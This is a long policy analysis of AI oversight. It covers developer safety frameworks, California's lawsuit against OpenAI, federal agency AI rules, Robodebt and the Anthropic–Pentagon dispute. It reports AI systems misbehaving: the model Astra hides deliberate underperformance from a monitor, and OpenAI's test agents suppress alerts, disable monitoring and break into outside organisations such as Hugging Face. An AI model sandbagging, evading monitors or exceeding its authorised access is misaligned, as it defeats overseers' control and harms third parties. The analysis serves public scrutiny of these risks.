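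Astra hid deliberate underperformance from a monitor, which is evidence that it meets the evasion part of the middle tier, although staff had told it to hide and tested only one kind of deception. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not specify which safeguards each one requires. So even a regulator who was sure a model had reached the highest tier would find it hard to identify a promise that OpenAI had broken.

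OpenAI's legal framework is harder to change than its Preparedness Framework. The company's lawyers oversee updates to the legal framework, and the law requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In August, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs without revising the Preparedness Framework. If it made a material change to its legal framework without publishing it, it would be breaking the law after 30 days.

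### Government testing before a release

Two government bodies do most of the testing that developers invite before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both depend on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and neither has the legal power to demand a model or block its release.

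OpenAI's legal framework says that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, and that it uses feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies "where appropriate". Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share a model with CAISI before publishing anything.

Voluntary testing can still be demanding, as AISI's simulated attacks with Astra showed. Government testers may also have knowledge that private testers lack, such as classified expertise on nuclear weapons. OpenAI plans to work with national security officials on how to assess nuclear weapons risks. But the developer controls the timetable and how much access testers get. AISI had no right to more time with Astra or to see its full reasoning.

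In June 2026, US officials influenced a release without any such right. They reportedly asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is why it began with a limited preview. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6 supports these reports, but it describes a request rather than an order.

OpenAI had reason to agree, since it depends on the US government's goodwill in many other matters. That dependence makes informal pressure effective, but the pressure is hard to check because officials did not have to meet a legal test, publish their reasons or allow an appeal. They could have been too cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol, or not cautious enough with Astra, for which they asked for no changes. Outsiders would have little basis for judging either decision.

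### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News reports that it was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". These include an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

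Appointing an external auditor would go beyond anything SB 53 requires. OpenAI already cites the accord as a reason for letting four outside assessors work inside the company. But a signatory would face no penalty under the accord if it chose an auditor that would defer to it, or appointed none.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told its customers that it was following the accord, a consumer protection agency could treat the claim as deceptive. In the United States, that agency would usually be the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to the Reuters article *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). An investigation is not a finding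 of wrongdoing, and the FTC may close it without bringing a case.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks also relies on general laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September. Around the end of that month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

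*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced California's suit against OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out the two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, in part by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that the testing harms a considerable number of people and the harm outweighs its social value.

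The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies. It calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General also points to OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

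OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state was targeting one company over a problem that all the major laboratories have found, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on either claim.

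Part of that reply has merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests, and what other careful developers were doing is relevant to whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If OpenAI misled its customers about its safeguards, its rivals' failures would not excuse that.

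The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The total is still far larger than the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September.

The state also writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, its own staff made the connection four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. The state also mentions foreign government databases that store sensitive health information in its complaint. It may be referring to the Australian Medicare portal, where OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records.

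The coalition of state attorneys general that wrote to OpenAI was wrong to say that the company "released" an experimental model in July, a claim relayed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The difference matters legally because California requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, not when it tests one.

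### What the suit could achieve

The state is asking for a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models. It is also seeking restitution, any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted that way instead, it would be $5 billion.

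The court order probably matters more than the money. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework, and it lets the developer decide what goes in that framework. A judge who ruled for the state could require particular safeguards in OpenAI's research clusters, including for models the company never intends to release. But judges are not experts in containing AI agents, and a case like this can take years, by which time OpenAI may have replaced every model involved.

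The dispute over the subpoena also shows how little a government can check without a right to inspect. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A subpoena has legal force, but the company still initially decides which files to hand over, and the state has to go to court to seek more. With powers like the European Commission's, California could also have asked for access to the models.

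### Where the developer's duties end

All these powers concern how the developer tests and protects a model, what it tells the public, and whether its own agents harm others. They do not determine what a public body may do with the finished model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

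Therefore, even if a welfare agency buys its model from a developer that has complied with every law in the table, a claimant's right to an explanation or an appeal must still come from the law that governs the agency.

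## How public bodies' own use of AI is overseen

In the United States, most of the rules for a federal agency's own use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The main document is OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a Biden-era memo. Its rules depend on what the agency does with a model's output, rather than on a computing threshold or a list of catastrophic capabilities, so a simple model that scores benefit claims can face stricter rules than a frontier chatbot. The memo doesn't bind state governments, which run many American benefit programmes, including unemployment insurance.

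### From listing a use to stopping it

A federal agency that wants a model to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigation has to do the following:

1. List the use in an inventory, which the agency updates at least once a year, sends to OMB and publishes.
2. Decide whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Only high-impact uses go through the remaining steps.
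3. Test the model for this purpose, in a way that reflects the results the agency expects in the real world. If a vendor won't reveal how the model works, staff can test it from outside by sending it cases and checking the answers.
4. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
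5. Train the people who will use the output, and give them suitable powers to intervene.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Monitor the system for errors and for changes in the data or in how staff use it, and take feedback from users and the public.
8. Safely stop using the AI if it does not meet these requirements.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this for high-impact uses. OMB wants the risk to be accepted by officials at the lowest appropriate level, preferably those responsible for the programme. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the risk. A programme manager knows far more about benefit claims than an agency head, but also has targets to meet and may badly want the tool.

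Agencies often buy these systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the inventories, found that contractors had worked on 72 per cent of the uses in full operation for which agencies gave details. M-25-22, the companion memo to M-25-21, tells agencies how to acquire AI, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains. M-25-21 recommends that agencies keep testing a product after buying it and check that the vendor has not trained it on the test data.

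OMB added a third memo, M-26-04, in December 2025. It requires agencies' contracts for language models to say that the models must be truthful and politically neutral, and it allows agencies to end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a breach. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for these terms in October 2026. Meeting both conditions does not show that a model is good at a particular task, such as spotting fraud.

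### The words "principal basis"

OMB lists fraud detection in government services among the AI uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the AI's output is not a principal basis for any decision. The agency then has to publish a summary of its reasoning but no longer has to follow steps 3 to 8.

Agencies have done this for 110 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Biden-era rules had applied a broader test, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight that had gained it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier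 policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether the output is part of the decision at all.

OMB has a reasonable motive for the narrower test, since an agency that must assess every minor tool will assess them all badly. But the test works poorly for fraud screening. An agency can truthfully say that an investigator makes the final decision, even though the investigator only looks at people the model has flagged.

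In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that many uses of AI in hiring are probably not high-impact if an official independently reviews the output, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under OMB's memo, however, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

Two months later, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency avoids the high-impact rules because a person checks the output, the rules should apply again when it loses that person. But somebody has to notice the loss, and agencies compile the inventory only once a year.

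Each agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. This safeguard is weakened because the officer's job also includes promoting AI in the agency.

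Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the usual practices where practicable and let people opt out "when possible". The exemption could matter a good deal, because nearly 60 per cent of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were in a pilot or had not yet started.

### A million benefit claims

Suppose the agency's model screens 1,000,000 claims, 1 per cent of which are fraudulent. The model catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

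| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged claims are fraudulent, about 15 per cent. Honest claims are so much more common than fraudulent ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The model still classifies about 95 per cent of all claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as about 95 per cent accurate.

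Testing before use should catch this, but only if the test has a realistic mix of claims. If staff tested the model on 10,000 old cases, half of them fraudulent because the agency kept good files on fraud, it would flag 4,500 fraudulent claims and 250 honest ones, and 95 per cent of its flags would be right. With 1,000 claims chosen at random, it would produce about 58 flags, of which about nine would be right. That sample would contain too few frauds to measure the catch rate well, but it would show that most flags are wrong. OMB's requirement that testing reflect real-world outcomes would rule out relying on the first test, but only if somebody at the agency knows why the mix matters.

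The official who signs the impact assessment then has to decide whether 49,500 wrong flags are acceptable, which depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they get a letter asking for a payslip, the agency might reasonably go ahead. If the flag stops their rent money, the agency should raise the model's threshold or drop the plan.

Human review helps less than one might expect. Spending half an hour on each flag would take 29,250 hours, or about a year's work for 17 people. If reviewers cleared four out of five wrongly flagged people and confirmed every correct flag, 9,900 honest people would still be under suspicion, along with 9,000 fraudsters. Reviewers who were rushed or inclined to trust the computer would clear fewer honest people.

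Monitoring can also fail if the agency counts only successful appeals as errors. Suppose 10 per cent of wrongly flagged people appeal, and all of them win. The agency would reverse 4,950 flags, or 8.5 per cent, and might conclude that the other 91.5 per cent were right. It would learn more by fully investigating a random sample of flags. If 15 out of 100 were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of correct flags would be 9 to 23 per cent, which is precise enough to justify stopping the system.

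### What a flagged claimant can do

A claimant can ask for the human review and appeal described in OMB's memo, but probably can't sue an agency that doesn't offer them. OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Enforceable rights come from older law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the government cuts off their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that for disability benefits, a full hearing after payments stop can be enough.

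Congress added a more specific protection in 1988 for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find people not entitled to a benefit. Before an agency cuts a payment because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. These requirements would help our claimant if the model relied on matched records, but they were not written for a model that infers fraud from patterns in a claim.

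A claimant whose payments stop can demand notice and a hearing, and can recover the missing money if they win. But if a model flags a claim and it then waits two months for an investigator, the claimant may never learn about the flag and may have no decision to appeal. Appeals also correct only one case at a time. Even if thousands of people win, the agency can leave the model's flagging threshold unchanged unless an auditor, a judge or its own staff connect the errors to it.

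Legal redress for harm caused by a public body's automated system can take years. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state's supreme court confirmed only in 2022 that they could seek damages.

### How well agencies comply

Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The article puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings puts it at 69 per cent, because they start from different 2024 totals. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop this was mainly because it had begun to include research projects.

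Agencies classed 445 of these uses, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. Nearly half of those (215) were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. This figure may overstate the problem, because it includes uses with only one item missing. If each of seven items had an independent 80 per cent chance of being completed, 79 per cent of uses would still lack at least one. A missing entry also doesn't prove that nobody did the work, but outsiders have no other way to tell, and these are the uses most likely to hurt people.

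The earlier figures looked better. *AI in Action*, a government summary of the 2024 inventory, reported impact assessments for over 80 per cent of the uses that affected rights or safety, and a way to appeal or opt out for nearly half of those that affected rights. The earlier and later figures measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that compliance got worse.

Some agencies added details to their entries around the April 2026 deadline and, in some cases, removed the high-impact label. Removing the label can correct a genuine mistake, but it also takes much less work than an impact assessment. The FBI had listed nine high-impact uses without completing the assessments, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

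The most detailed evidence is about the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The Treasury's tax inspector general examined five high-impact models that help the IRS choose its cases. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that two had no impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. Four of the five had no documents showing that anyone had tested the data, although staff said they had checked it. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* quotes the inspector general's warning that such gaps could lead to "inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs".

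The IRS's own policy calls for an independent review of every high-impact use of AI. Managers said they had still not received guidance from the Treasury as of July 2026, three months after the deadline. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November. OMB's memo would have required it to stop using any model that did not comply, but the inspector general's two recommendations covered assessments and data checks and did not call for shutting anything down. The requirement to stop using a system may be OMB's strictest rule, but the agency that runs the system has to apply it.

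The inventories also omit some AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 126 active uses at the IRS in June 2025. The IRS left 65 of them out of its public reporting because they were too sensitive or were research.

Use of ordinary chatbots is also hard to track because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report certain widely used commercial products in consolidated form. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If a caseworker asks one of these chatbots whether a claim looks suspicious, that use may never appear as a separate entry.

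### Who can check an agency

| Overseer | What it can obtain | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The agency's records, and outside companies' documents by subpoena | Nothing directly; it publishes findings and recommendations |
| GAO | Agency records, if necessary by suing | Nothing directly; agencies can reject its recommendations |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Changes in the law and in the agency's budget |
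| Courts | Evidence from both sides in a case | An order to stop, to reconsider a decision or to pay |
| Journalists and the public | Records under the Freedom of Information Act | Release of records, by suing |

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit, so they can read files and question staff even when there has been no scandal. Their independence is limited because a president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with more than a dozen at once in January 2025.

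The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can examine the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) rules as well as the agencies that follow them. Its experts identified ten privacy problems that AI creates, of which OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). One gap was how to audit systems that process sensitive information. GAO recommended more guidance but cannot make OMB write it.

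Congress has more power than either auditor. The inventory requirement began in a 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote it into law, so OMB cannot abolish it, though it can change the inventory's form. But OMB wrote most of the high-impact rules, and a later administration could weaken them without a vote in Congress.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to examine agencies' AI surveillance tools, among other things. From January they can call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. They lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so it will be harder for them to put new legal limits on these tools than to get information about them.

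Courts can issue orders that bind agencies, but only after somebody who knows that the agency used AI brings a case. Public records can show that it did, if they exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026) dates to August 2026 in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, sets out what agencies should keep. Under the guidance, typing a question into an AI system doesn't by itself create a federal record, but relying on the answer in a decision may. Some AI records count as "transitory", and staff may destroy those once they no longer need them.

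The agency should keep each flag the benefits model raises and the reasons for it, since investigators act on them. A caseworker's informal exchange with a chatbot is more likely to be lost, even if it shaped the caseworker's opinion of the claimant.

Requests that search only for "artificial intelligence" could also miss the newest documents. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead in most official documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

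### Military and intelligence use

OMB's memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, such as one for intelligence work, military command or weapons. A model that proposes bombing targets therefore does not need an impact assessment under the memo. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the inventory and the high-impact rules. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses in the inventory, but the high-impact rules still apply to its ordinary administrative systems. For example, a model that screens applicants for a civilian job at the Pentagon may need an impact assessment.

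OMB points to separate policies for the excluded systems, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

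Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They look for realistic testing, safeguards against unintended attacks, and compliance with the law of war. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming missiles.

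Software that recommends targets for a person to approve generally falls outside the senior review too, because the person selects the target. This raises a similar problem to "principal basis", since an officer with 20 seconds per recommendation formally makes the decision but may have little chance to disagree.

According to Brookings, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro. The public would not have learned of that use through any of the civilian steps, and its limits would depend on military rules and any terms the developer had written into its contract. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo pushes those agencies to speed up their work on AI and to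 work more closely with AI companies.

Directive 3000.09 is public, and Congress has required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to it within 30 days. Test results, target lists and operational details are usually classified, but a few overseers can see some of this material. The congressional intelligence and armed services committees receive classified briefings. Inspectors general and GAO have staff with security clearances, though GAO has often had trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. The secretary of defense can block an inspector general's audit to protect sensitive operations, but must explain the decision to Congress.

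These overseers can object in private, cut off funding or change the law, but they usually cannot tell the public what they found. Someone harmed by a strike has even fewer options, because judges often defer to the executive on military matters and the government can keep secret evidence out of court.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act imposes comparable duties by statute. AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, counts as high-risk. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The body must also register its use of the system, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected people that it is being used. A person subject to a significant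 adverse decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the AI's role.

The EU law exempts AI that doesn't materially influence a decision, a test similar to the American one. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a model that scores individual claimants for fraud would probably stay covered, even if an investigator made every final decision.

Most of this protection is not yet in force. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, and those for benefits systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so oversight of those uses depends on each country's own law. If a police force used the same system against ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use.

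The UK has concentrated on disclosure. Government policy, rather than statute, requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the record describes how the tool works, what data it uses, who oversees it and what risks the department has found. Departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security, and they can publish a record without anyone having approved the tool.

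How informative a record is also depends on what the department puts in it. The Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of a model that vetted requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It found statistically significant differences in how the model treated different groups. The public learned of this in 2024 because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

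## Whether a developer's review can stand in for oversight of government use

A developer's tests measure what a frontier model could do if the most dangerous users had it, but a government office can harm many people even with a system that can do very little. An agency that buys the model therefore has reason to check it again, even though the developer has paid specialists to run hundreds of tests and has published a long system card, which is more than most agencies could afford to do.

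### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare department ran a debt recovery programme known as Robodebt. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't prove their earnings, which often required payslips from years earlier, the department divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. It then demanded repayment of any benefits they wouldn't have been entitled to on those earnings.

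Averaging works for someone with a steady income, which many people on benefits don't have. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her yearly income is $26,000, so the averaged figure is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the department would calculate an overpayment of

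13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $5,525.

She actually owes nothing.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that social security law did not allow debts calculated this way. The Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The commission found the scheme cost over A$500 million more than it saved. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

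No capability threshold would have caught this, because the calculation only required dividing by 26. If the department had used a frontier model, the developer would have tested whether it could help make a pathogen or break into a browser, and the results would have had no bearing on the woman's $5,525 bill. All the disputed debts together come to less than 1 per cent of the smallest loss that OpenAI's definition of severe harm could cover. The useful questions were whether the department had the legal power to raise these debts and whether people could realistically disprove them.

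Public oversight did not work well either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. A tribunal set aside individual debts, but the department kept using averaging and did not file an appeal that could have produced a binding ruling. It gave up the method only in November 2019, after about four years, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. The government's own lawyers had raised the problem at the start.

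The bodies that eventually dealt with Robodebt had powers that no developer has. A court could declare a debt invalid and approve repayments, and the royal commission could make ministers testify. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor and audit them. A developer's assurance that the software was safe would not have replaced either.

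### What the developer can see

A developer could try to do more by monitoring how an agency uses its model. It can often monitor ordinary commercial customers' requests and the model's answers, which may reveal someone asking for help with an attack. But those exchanges would not reveal whether a claimant got a letter she could understand, because that happens outside the model.

A developer may see nothing of how the government uses its model on a classified network. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not read the Defense Department's prompts to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Once the model was on the department's systems, Anthropic could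 not change it or switch it off.

The contract banned certain uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. If an analyst had used Claude to sort through millions of Americans' phone records, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the department, a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

### Whom the developer answers to

Even a developer that discovered a breach could do little for the people affected. It could complain to the agency or end the contract, but ending the contract would not get a wrongly accused person an apology or a refund. Someone whose records the agency had searched is not a party to the contract, generally could not enforce it, and might never find out about the search.

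A developer's executives are not elected. They might set stricter limits than a legislature would, but they might also loosen them the next year, and the public would have no right to be consulted about either decision.

A developer that sells to an agency also has a financial reason not to look too hard for misuse. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company later told the court that full exclusion from government and defence work could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Its refusal to give way in 2026 shows that a company can put a principle ahead of a very large customer, but in the same negotiations Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. Limits that depend on a seller's willingness to lose money will probably vary widely between sellers.

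### How the Anthropic dispute began

The best argument for private control is that a company can refuse, in its contract terms, to supply its model for certain uses before any law forbids them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested the limits of such a refusal.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted both bans for about two years, and during that time it cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting.

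In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

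Anthropic gave different reasons for keeping its two limits:

- **Autonomous weapons:** Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be.
- **Domestic surveillance:** AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

The weapons limit is based mostly on a claim about the model, which its developer is well placed to make and the department could test. The surveillance limit depends much more on a view of what the law should say. Anthropic's engineers can explain what AI would make possible, but they have no special authority to decide whether the government should do it.

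On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

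The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, sent Amodei revised contract language and told him they were "very close".

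### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) because the department had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them are heard in different courts. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the court wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation.

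The courts then reached opposite results on much the same facts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attribute much of the difference to the statutes' wording.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
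| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Harmed Anthropic | Harmless error |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The department may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

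The courts' disagreement over the government's motive is the hardest to resolve. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority, which reasoned that the department acted only when negotiations failed. According to the majority, the department had kept negotiating even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

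In California, Judge Rita Lin drew a different conclusion from the timing. Anthropic's limits were already in place when the department cleared it for classified work, and their private talks were polite. The claim of a supply chain risk appeared in the record only after the dispute became public, and the department's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the department wanted another supplier, but not why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement implied. The desire to make an example of Anthropic explains that much better. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, so its account of the motive is more plausible for that exclusion than for the whole campaign.

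### When a safeguard counts as manipulation

The government originally argued that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The D.C. Circuit majority instead held that Anthropic "manipulates" the product, within the meaning of the 2018 law, by training Claude before deployment to refuse certain tasks.

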